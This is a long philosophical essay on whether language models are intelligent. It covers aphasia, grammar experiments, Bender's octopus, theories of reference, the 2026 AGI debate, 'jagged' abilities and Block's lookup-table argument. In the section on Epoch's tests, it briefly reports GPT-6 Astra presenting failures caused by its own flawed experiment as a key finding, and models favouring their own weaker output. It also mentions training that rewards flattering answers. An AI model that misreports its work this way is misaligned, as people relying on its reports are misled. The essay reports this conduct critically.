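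They based the distinction partly on evidence that language and reasoning use different circuits in the human brain. Some of it comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Van Dijk mentions that such people may still compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about what others are thinking. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three patients with severe grammatical impairments who could still solve arithmetic problems with brackets, which are structured somewhat like sentences with clauses inside them.

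These cases show that an adult can reason without much command of language. A definition of intelligence that required language would therefore exclude people who are plainly intelligent. But these patients had learned to reason before they lost their language, so their cases don't show that a mind could develop the same abilities without ever having had language.

They also don't show that fluent language can exist without reasoning. Even if people can reason without language, fluent language may still depend on reasoning. Evidence that it doesn't has to come from fluent speakers who reason badly, and early language models provide some. GPT-3.5 wrote fluent English but solved none of the 360 planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it. It did respond to logic in simpler tasks, so it wasn't entirely without reasoning. Still, its English was far better than its planning, which would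 be surprising in a person.

The claim that models have mastered only the formal part of language is now out of date as a general claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the same planning problems, and other models have proved open conjectures. The distinction between formal and functional ability is still useful for understanding this progress. GPT-3.5's grammar was already good, so later models must have improved mostly in functional ability.

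Van Dijk doubts that tests can cleanly separate the two competences in a model. A psychologist can assess someone with aphasia through music or shapes, but most tests of language models consist of text. In one test, a child sees that a Smarties box contains a pencil and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. A child who answers "Smarties" has probably distinguished the friend's false belief from what is really in the box. A model that gives the same answer may have done so too, or it may have relied on some relation between the wording of the question and that of the answer.

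Rewriting the question helps only if the new version breaks that relation. Tests that use little or no language avoid more of the problem. For example, GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is hard to attribute to skill with English.

### What the grammar experiments show

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave an example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are not grammatical. Chomsky argued that a statistical model could treat both as equally remote from English, so grammar must be something other than frequency. For decades, many linguists thought that no system could learn the rules of a language from data alone.

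Researchers use minimal pairs to test whether a model has learned grammar. Each pair consists of two sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. Researchers usually compare the probabilities the model assigns rather than asking it which sentence is correct, because a model might have learned the grammar but be bad at answering questions about it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even if it gives some other word a higher probability than both. Millière and Buckner report that modern models do well on a wide range of such tests, including ones where the related words are far apart.

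A model trained on most of the internet may have seen many similar sentences. To rule this out, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the subject is right beside its verb, as in "The keys are here". This text fits two rules equally well, matching the verb to its subject or matching it to the nearest noun. The models still matched the verb to its subject in new sentences with many words between the two. They had therefore generalized beyond their data as an English speaker would.

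Karim Lasri and colleagues erased a model's internal information about whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and the model became worse at choosing the right form of the verb. That information therefore helped the model produce grammatical sentences.

The evidence is less clear for sentences with unfamiliar structures. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and people can keep adding phrases to "the cup on the table in the kitchen". When researchers trained transformers on small artificial datasets, the networks were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely at new structures, such as longer chains of phrases than they had trained on. Later researchers traced many of these failures to quirks in how the datasets represented the meanings of sentences. Networks did much better once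 the researchers removed the quirks.

Together, these results are strong evidence that statistical learning can discover grammatical structure. They don't refute Chomsky's better-known argument about children, called the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" and say "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child could easily form the simpler rule of moving the first "is", which gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" The sentences children hear are compatible with many such wrong rules. Children reliably avoid these rules even though nobody explicitly corrects their grammar, so Chomsky concludes that they must be born with something that guides them to the right ones.

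A large language model learns from far more words than a child hears, and from written text and computer code instead of speech, so its success doesn't show that a child could learn grammar in the same way. The small models in the BabyLM Challenge are more relevant because they got good results with a child-sized amount of text. Those results weaken the case for inborn grammar, though most of the models trained on the same text many times, which no child does.

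The argument about children concerns how people acquire grammar, not whether a model has it. Someone could believe that human grammar is largely innate and still accept that a model has learned the same rules from a trillion words.

### The octopus and the parrot

A system could know all the grammar of a language without knowing what any of it means. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a story. Two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

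The octopus handles small talk well because it has seen plenty of it. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, which is what a speaker intends to communicate. Because training text contains only the words, they conclude that a language model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how probable the combinations are, without reference to meaning.

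Antipov reports that Bender still sees no convincing signs of thinking in current models. When people read connected text, they automatically assume that someone's thoughts and intentions lie behind it, and she argues that they supply the meaning of a chatbot's answers in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) also considers "intelligence" an ill-defined concept with roots in race science and denies that "artificial intelligence" has ever referred to a coherent set of technologies.

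The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour with a definition of meaning. The prediction is that a system trained only on text will fail when it needs to know about the things the text describes. This was reasonable in 2020, when GPT-2 gave useless advice about the bear, but current models give sensible advice. Their training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Experiments can test how much a system can learn about the world from text. Othello-GPT, for instance, learned to track the state of a board from lists of moves alone.

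Many current models also train on images, and Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from text alone.

The definition is harder to test. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, advice about the bear from a system without intentions would be meaningless no matter how good it was. This view is consistent, but it gives no reason to deny that a model is intelligent on a functional definition, which concerns what the system can do.

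Bender's point about readers explains the success of ELIZA well, and probably much of the success of GPT-4.5 in five minutes of small talk. It can't explain why a proof checker accepts a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because the checker is a program that doesn't read anything into the text. Bender could reply that a formal proof consists purely of symbols and rules, so checking it involves no meaning. That seems right, but it implies that a system can do some of the most difficult intellectual work by manipulating symbols. Models could then have a good deal of intelligence even if they don't grasp meaning.

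Bender says that people, unlike machines, attach meaning to words. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) objects to this claim because he suspects that nobody can explain how people do it. Without such an explanation, it is hard to check whether a machine does the same thing.

### Where a model's words might get their meaning

One theory is that a word gets its meaning from its role among other words and thoughts. Someone blind from birth can know that red is a colour, that it is closer to orange than to blue, and that drivers stop at a red light. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models learn such roles from text. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither refers to a clear object in the world.

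Ned Block, one of the philosophers who developed this theory, counted a word's links to perception and action as part of its role, and a text-only model lacks those links. Millière and Buckner add that learning which words occur together may only simulate the inferences that give a word its role. These objections are stronger for some words than for others. The meaning of "all" lies almost entirely in the inferences it permits, and the best models draw those inferences correctly even with invented nouns such as "zimons" and "blargs". The theory therefore gives more support to the view that these models understand "all" than to the view that they understand "red".

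Other philosophers appeal to the history of words. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because a chain of speakers connects its present use to an original act of naming. A person who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still use "Feynman" to ask where he taught. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, since it learned them from people who were part of the chain.

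Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from, and it's unclear whether a model can intend anything. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition is enough. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that a puzzle remains because models can also name new things, such as part of a picture they have just made from typed characters, and no earlier speaker could have passed that name on. They suggest that we may credit a model with intentions if that best explains what it does.

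If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a model's words can refer to Feynman, but so can the words on a printed page. This rebuts the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but it isn't evidence for or against the model's intelligence. The ability to name new things is more relevant, because copying can't explain it.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look to the model's later training instead. They start from the idea that an internal state represents something if a selection process has given it the function of tracking that thing. For example, evolution gave frogs a brain state that tracks flies because frogs with that state caught more flies. If a bee triggers the state, the frog has made a mistake.

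Pretraining on text seems to select only for internal states that track other words. If a training text wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model gets a lower loss for predicting "Sydney" than for predicting "Canberra". Later, people rank the model's answers, and someone who knows the facts will prefer "Canberra". Training on these rankings can favour internal states because they match the world, which would give those states the function of representing it.

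People also prefer answers that flatter them or agree with their mistakes, so their rankings select for accuracy only imperfectly. Training on problems with checkable results fits the argument better, because a program that crashes gets no reward, however pleasant it is to read. But such training covers mainly code and mathematics, so the argument may hold for a model's representation of a computer program but not for its representation of Australia.

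### Part of intelligence, or evidence for it?

Whether language is part of intelligence depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing a tenth of the total score, while Chollet excludes language from his puzzles. Legg and Hutter would count it only where it helps an agent to earn rewards. The patients with aphasia are a good reason not to make language a requirement. Someone who can no longer form a sentence but can still solve logic puzzles has lost an important ability but is still intelligent.

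Language can still be evidence of intelligence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an unintelligent system would be to produce the same words. Until recently, only people could hold a fluent conversation, so fluency was almost conclusive. Systems like GPT-3.5, which wrote well but planned very badly, have made fluency much weaker evidence, at least for machines. In people, fluency and reasoning usually develop together, but developers can train a model to be fluent first.

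Descartes was right to care more about the range of sensible answers than about fluency. A model that can explain its solution to an unfamiliar problem, answer objections to it and correct a mistake that someone points out shows abilities beyond fluency. An interrogator testing a model's intelligence would learn more from that kind of questioning than from small talk.

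## Does broad performance add up to general intelligence?

A model that solves an unfamiliar problem and defends its solution has shown real ability, but perhaps only with one kind of problem. General intelligence also requires breadth. In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already have enough breadth.

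Chen and colleagues weren't the first to argue that language models already have general intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. ENIAC's generality followed from its design, because its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions. Nobody can tell from a language model's design whether it is general, so Chen and colleagues have to argue from what the models do.

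### From human beings to machines in six steps

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises much of the argument, and the excerpts at Daily Nous supply the rest:

1. Human beings have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues assume this and set aside the view that nobody has it.
2. A common definition of general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. "A human" could mean one person or all human experts taken together. No single person would meet the second standard, so the fair comparison is with an individual.
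3. What makes individuals generally intelligent is breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, not just dabbling in them.
4. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes. It doesn't require universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task. It doesn't require human likeness, since the brain is only one way to build a mind, or superintelligence, which no person has.
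5. Evidence comes at three levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level means revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. The best models have reached the first two levels.
6. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do. By the same inference, the models have it too.

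Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces this argument to functionalism. That is only partly right, because functionalists also care about a system's inner organisation, and all the evidence here is behavioural. The definition in step 2 considers only inputs and outputs, but step 6 goes further and infers an ability that explains the behaviour.

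The claims about performance have held up well. Models have since proved open conjectures, which is superhuman-level performance, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems up to research level. Competent practical reasoning is harder to confirm, because no test measures it well.

In a 2025 survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches (using more data, larger models and more computing power) would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). This conflicts with Chen and colleagues less than it appears to, because AGI has no agreed definition. Someone who thinks that AGI must be able to run a company unaided could have doubted that scaling would produce it and still agree with Chen and colleagues about what the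 models of 2026 can do. It is also debatable whether training models to reason on checkable problems counts as scaling or as a new approach. The survey was also conducted before the 2026 models existed, so it is limited evidence about them.

### Human tasks and human standards

Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but later answer the objection that language models have no bodies by calling the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias". Controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, so their own definition seems to require it.

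They have a partial defence. A university can require a foreign degree to be equivalent to its own without requiring the same courses. Similarly, humans could be the standard for how much a system must be able to do, without being the standard for exactly which tasks it must do. Their definition also says "almost all", which allows exceptions. But the university still needs a rule for deciding which courses a student can do without, and calling a requirement biased doesn't provide that rule.

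Chen and colleagues also appeal to examples such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move. His case shows that a person can lose the ability to move and remain generally intelligent, though it doesn't show whether a mind could develop without ever having a body. We could give similar examples for many other abilities. The patients with aphasia, for instance, had impaired language but could still do arithmetic. In each example, a person loses one ability and keeps nearly all the others, so even together the examples don't show that a system could lack several of these abilities at once and still be generally intelligent.

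Chen and colleagues say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Will Conner, also at Daily Nous, replies that this shows at most that the alien is intelligent, when the question is whether it has *general* intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter doubts that "an LLM" is a definite thing, since only convention separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation from the next. This seems too strong as a claim about what exists, because each model has its own weights, which we can tell apart from another's. But the doubt raises a real problem with the evidence. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, while other models won the olympiad medals, and these results can't be combined because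 evidence of general intelligence has to come from a single system. The problem mattered more in February than it does now, because individual models such as GPT-6 Astra do well in many domains.

Another commenter accuses Chen and colleagues of using a low standard where it suits them, because they compare models with one person even though the models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter likens this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

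If intelligence means what a system can do, the resources it uses don't affect whether it is intelligent, but they do affect the inference in step 6. When a student passes a medical examination, we infer that she understands medicine partly because she couldn't have memorised a million similar questions. A model might have memorised them, so the same score is weaker evidence that it understands medicine.

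### Has AGI been redefined?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they first object that the claim depends on changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and that people have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores.

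The charge doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' definition. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is a demanding standard, and their critic Story calls it the usual one. The charge fits their evidence better, since examinations and olympiads test only some of those tasks.

Relying on Legg and Hutter also creates a problem for Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who object that a model gets the right results by the wrong kind of process. Legg and Hutter's measure counts only an agent's rewards, so anyone who accepts it as the proper standard can't make that objection.

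### Benchmarks and paid work

The second objection is that benchmarks are weak evidence of general intelligence. Developers increasingly train models for the tests, so models with high scores may not do as well on slightly different work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the Turing test, which chatbots have passed in some versions by exploiting gullible judges. They are right about the test, but it is only the lowest of the three levels of evidence. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with Matjaž Perc, Quattrociocchi and Capraro also accept that models now routinely pass the Turing test.

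They support the objection with economic evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He made this forecast before the models of 2026 existed. Even if it proves correct, the reason could be that firms are slow to adopt the technology.

The Remote Labor Index measures the models' work more directly. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. At the benchmark's release, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the figure at 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which still fell short on most projects. Even a high score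 would be limited evidence. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, unlike whole jobs.

Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claims about the models went out of date within the year. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but by November METR had found that the best could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They dismissed early solutions to Erdős problems as quick recombinations of known techniques. It is hard to say the same of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Their claim that models depend on people to set tasks and correct the results has held up better. Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, and researchers at OpenAI still decide which of their agents' results to pursue.

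### The same verdict by a different route

The third objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons also sorted new photographs correctly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues observe that this is no reason to credit pigeons with flexible reasoning. But the pigeons had learned one skill, while Chen and colleagues argue from success at a great many tasks.

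*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models' ratings of news sources with those of experts and ordinary participants. A Scientific American article by one of the researchers says that 50 people took part, and that both people and models had to rate each source's credibility and justify the rating. The models often agreed with the experts. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people frequently withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was stated in the material.

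Loru and colleagues are more cautious in their own summary, writing that the results "suggest" that models "may" rely on associations between words instead of reasoning about context. An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), had no human participants, but its results show why caution makes sense. Three models from 2024 rated 2,302 news sites as reliable or unreliable based on the text of each home page. The models agreed with professional raters on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites.

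The researchers then gave two of the models only the web addresses. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies a label wrongly or misses a case that deserves it. GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 0.85 to 0.78. The models could therefore judge most sites nearly as well by reputation as by reading them.

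People may also judge a site by its address, since someone who recognizes the BBC or a notorious hoax site doesn't need to read the page. The prompt in this version also allowed only two ratings, with no option for uncertainty. A better test would use current models, hide the names of the outlets and let both people and models answer "not sure".

If a better test confirmed that the processes differ, Chen and colleagues could accept the result, because they don't require human likeness. (Maudlin argues that a system could behave perfectly and have no intelligence at all, but that is a separate question.) A difference in process would threaten their argument only if the models' process worked on the tasks tested so far and failed on others. We can check for that directly by seeing whether models that succeed on one task also succeed on similar ones.

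### Jagged intelligence

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes how AI systems get excellent results on some problems but fail surprisingly on others that look much the same. One of her examples is a school math problem from the Apple study in which irrelevant remarks lowered models' scores. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A system that treats every number in a problem as relevant will subtract the 5 and get 185.

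Mitchell observes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, while in AI systems it doesn't. A teacher who has seen a pupil solve the original problem would expect her to solve the one with the small kiwis too. If we can't expect this of a model, its broad success may come from a very large collection of narrow skills, each learned from many examples, rather than from general intelligence. Both explanations predict high scores on familiar kinds of tests, but a general ability should mostly carry over to unfamiliar variations, while a collection of narrow skills should often fail on them.

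Mitchell's examples come from older models. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the best models are still uneven, but that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and he considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version, though accurate, was joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It could correct each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. These are one user's informal tests,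 so we can't infer from them how common such faults are, but they suggest that the unevenness now lies more in taste and judgement than in facts or arithmetic.

### Confident errors

In response to the complaint that models invent facts, Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that models' mistakes are quite different from people's. Another commenter there adds that a philosophy professor could tell you the rough limits of her knowledge, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

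The second complaint is more serious, and pointing out that people also make mistakes does not answer it. Two systems can make the same number of mistakes but differ greatly in how well they identify the answers they are likely to get wrong. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first marks 25 of her answers as doubtful, and these include 18 of her 20 mistakes, so only two of her other 75 answers are wrong. The second marks none, so any answer he gives has a one in five chance of being wrong. The first adviser has an ability that the second lacks, and a functional definition of intelligence can take it into account.

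Marcus goes further in *Humans versus Machines*, writing that language models never check their facts. That is no longer true of models that work as agents. While building the Auden site, Fable had some agents criticise the text and others compare its claims with the sources. Such checks can catch a wrong date, but they missed the joyless design, perhaps because the checking agents had the same poor judgement as the agent that made it.

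### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. A model's score is the share of Epoch's requirements for human work that its output meets, and at 100% Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models scored 100% on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This gap is stronger support than Acemoglu's forecast for the objection that benchmarks are weak evidence.

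The failures in an earlier round resemble the ones Mollick saw. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Both models averaged 65% across the 11 tasks in that round. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. In the November round, models preferred their own output to better human work, which may help explain why they leave such faults uncorrected.

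The results understate the models' abilities for two reasons. First, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If testers drop the tasks that models have mastered, the models will always seem to fail at everything. Second, a model fails a task if it misses even one of many requirements.

It is also a standard for specialists. Epoch doesn't expect its designers to run experiments, and most adults would probably fail every task on the list. So the test doesn't show that models fall below Chen and colleagues' standard, which is an individual person. It does count against the claim that models have reached expert level in practical reasoning, because mistaking a flaw in one's own experiment for a discovery is a failure of practical reasoning.

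### How uneven can a general ability be?

People are uneven too, and a brilliant mathematician may write poor software, so unevenness alone can't disqualify a system. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch's indexes but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. This unevenness is mild, and nobody would deny that a person has general intelligence because of a similar difference.

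Like models, people sometimes solve one problem but fail another with the same logical structure, which seems more damaging to a claim of general intelligence. For example, they may fail the Wason selection task when it uses letters and numbers but solve it when it uses drinkers and ages. Human intelligence might well look jagged to someone whose reasoning didn't depend on the subject. Our gaps surprise us less than a model's because we are used to our own and can usually predict other people's.

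How much a gap in ability matters depends partly on the work. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. A worker with a 90% chance of success at each step finishes about 35% of projects. Another worker, who always completes nine of the steps but always fails the tenth, has the same average success rate per step but finishes no projects. This may partly explain why models with excellent benchmark scores complete so few freelance projects.

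In practice, the second worker would ask a colleague to do the tenth step, or learn to do it. People get by with large gaps in their abilities because they often notice the gaps and work around them. Chen and colleagues accept that general intelligence has no exact threshold, so it would be arbitrary to say that a system may fail at 10% of tasks but not at 20%. A better test is whether the system can recognise its weaknesses and do something about them.

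The best models do well on half of this test. Fable was able to repair each fault in the Auden site within minutes, but it hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. A model can often find and fix a mistake without help when a failed program or a rejected proof exposes it, but it still often needs a person to notice a dull website or a misread experiment. The case for general intelligence is therefore much stronger for work that exposes a model's mistakes.

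## Could a system give all the right answers and still not be intelligent?

Even if a model noticed and corrected all its mistakes, until nobody could find a task on which it did worse than a person, some philosophers would still say it might not be intelligent, because a system could in principle give perfect answers by a process that requires no intelligence. Their standard example is a machine that finds everything it says in a lookup table.

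### A machine that looks everything up

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea to a sketch that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), worked it out in detail. He argues against the view that intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to whatever anyone might say. The word "capacity" protects this view from some easy objections, because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid doesn't give sensible answers but still has the capacity to.

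Block's argument runs as follows:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. With enough time, a team of programmers could list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A machine could store this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. At every later turn, it finds a conversation that matches everything typed so far.
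4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything, which makes it intelligent according to the definition.
5. But all it does is match and copy text. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to give sensible replies is not enough for intelligence.

The fifth step is the one a critic is most likely to reject. Block supports it by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of that pun. This isn't true of programs in general, since a chess program can find moves that never occurred to its authors. He also describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly without any skill at chess. (The programmers aren't essential to the example. Block thinks that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence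 by a cosmic accident, because its processing is so simple.)

A committed behaviourist can still call the table intelligent. That is consistent, but it gives up the distinction between working out an answer and copying one, which teachers rely on when they mark exams. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Unlike us, for example, it couldn't discuss any news from after the programmers finished the list. Block replies that the programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, and that someone who is out of date can still be intelligent.

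The argument refutes black-box definitions, at least for anyone who accepts the fifth step. In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) go further and object that functional definitions in general could let "elaborate lookup tables" qualify as intelligent. The objection applies to some functional definitions but not others. A big enough table scores high on Legg and Hutter's measure, and Ng accepts systems that memorise. But the table scores zero on Chollet's formula, because the table starts with the whole solution. A functionalist can exclude it too, since nothing in the table plays the role of drawing a conclusion or revising a belief.

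Block's argument rules out only one way of producing answers, and it doesn't require an intelligent system to work as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just like us, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

### How big would the table be?

Suppose a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words, and each token is one of 50,000. There are then 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a lookup table with one entry per atom could cover only conversations of up to 17 tokens.

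The table could be smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's tokens multiply the number of entries. If the interrogator types half of the conversation, about 10²³⁴⁹ entries are enough. Most of those are nonsense, and Block cites an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour of sensible conversation, but even a table of that size would be impossible to build.

Shieber uses these numbers to defend behavioural tests. He adds a condition to the definition that Block attacked, which is that the system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He then argues that a conversation can show whether a system meets this condition:

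1. The universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.
2. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts.
3. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more plausible texts than a store of 10²⁰⁰ bits could cover.
4. People speak about 200 words a minute. A machine that relied on memory would therefore run out of answers in less than a minute, even if it were as large as the universe.

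Shieber later refined the estimate. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014) accounts for the radius of the machine's storage, and *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a limit of only a few seconds.

A machine could get through one conversation by luck, so the tester has to repeat the test. By Shieber's formula, a system that can handle at most half of all possible conversations has less than one chance in 10²⁷ of handling more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. This result depends on the conversations being chosen at random, but real testers return to familiar topics, which a developer is most likely to have prepared for.

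Block anticipated this kind of reply. A definition that forbids enormous storage restricts how the system works, so anyone who adopts it has accepted that behaviour alone is not enough. Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in his 2026 comments at Daily Nous. He agrees that the table would be larger than the visible universe but considers this "beside the point", because the example is about the concept of intelligence. Defining gold as shiny yellow metal would be wrong even if nobody ever found another metal that looked like it.

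Maudlin is right about the definition, and Shieber grants that Block is right in principle. But the table's size matters a great deal when weighing the evidence. No table that large can exist, so a real system that keeps answering unpredictable questions well must produce most of its answers from something much smaller.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has discussed a stronger version of this reply. In this version, we could explain how a small program talks so well only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons. He finds the idea very interesting but hesitates to conclude that having a mind depends on how fast a system's storage needs grow. His caution seems justified, because a limit on storage rules out only machines that would have to store too much. Block also describes a smaller machine, which the calculations about the universe don't rule out, that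 combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA. He suggests that it might do as well in a long test as most people would, given how bored and distracted they would get.

Maudlin also claims that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. The lookup table example can't answer that question, because language models work differently from a lookup table.

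His argument about evidence is better. In a grocery shop, we can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If we learned that many people were making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough, and we might need to cut the fruit open. Engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so human-like text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person or an evolved alien. This is a good reason to examine the models more closely.

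### Why a language model is not a lookup table

Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally machines like Block's, partly because the models can memorise only a limited amount. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated this limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT. At that rate, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could memorise about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that text holds roughly 60 trillion bits, about 2,000 times what the model could memorise.

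A store of that size would be useless as a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts. Storing a one-token reply to each would take about 39 billion bits, which is more than the store can hold. Yet the model gives sensible answers to new prompts hundreds of tokens long. Larger models can memorise more, but none comes close to holding a table for prompts of that length. Even a perfect memory of the training text would not have contained the proofs of open conjectures that models found in 2026.

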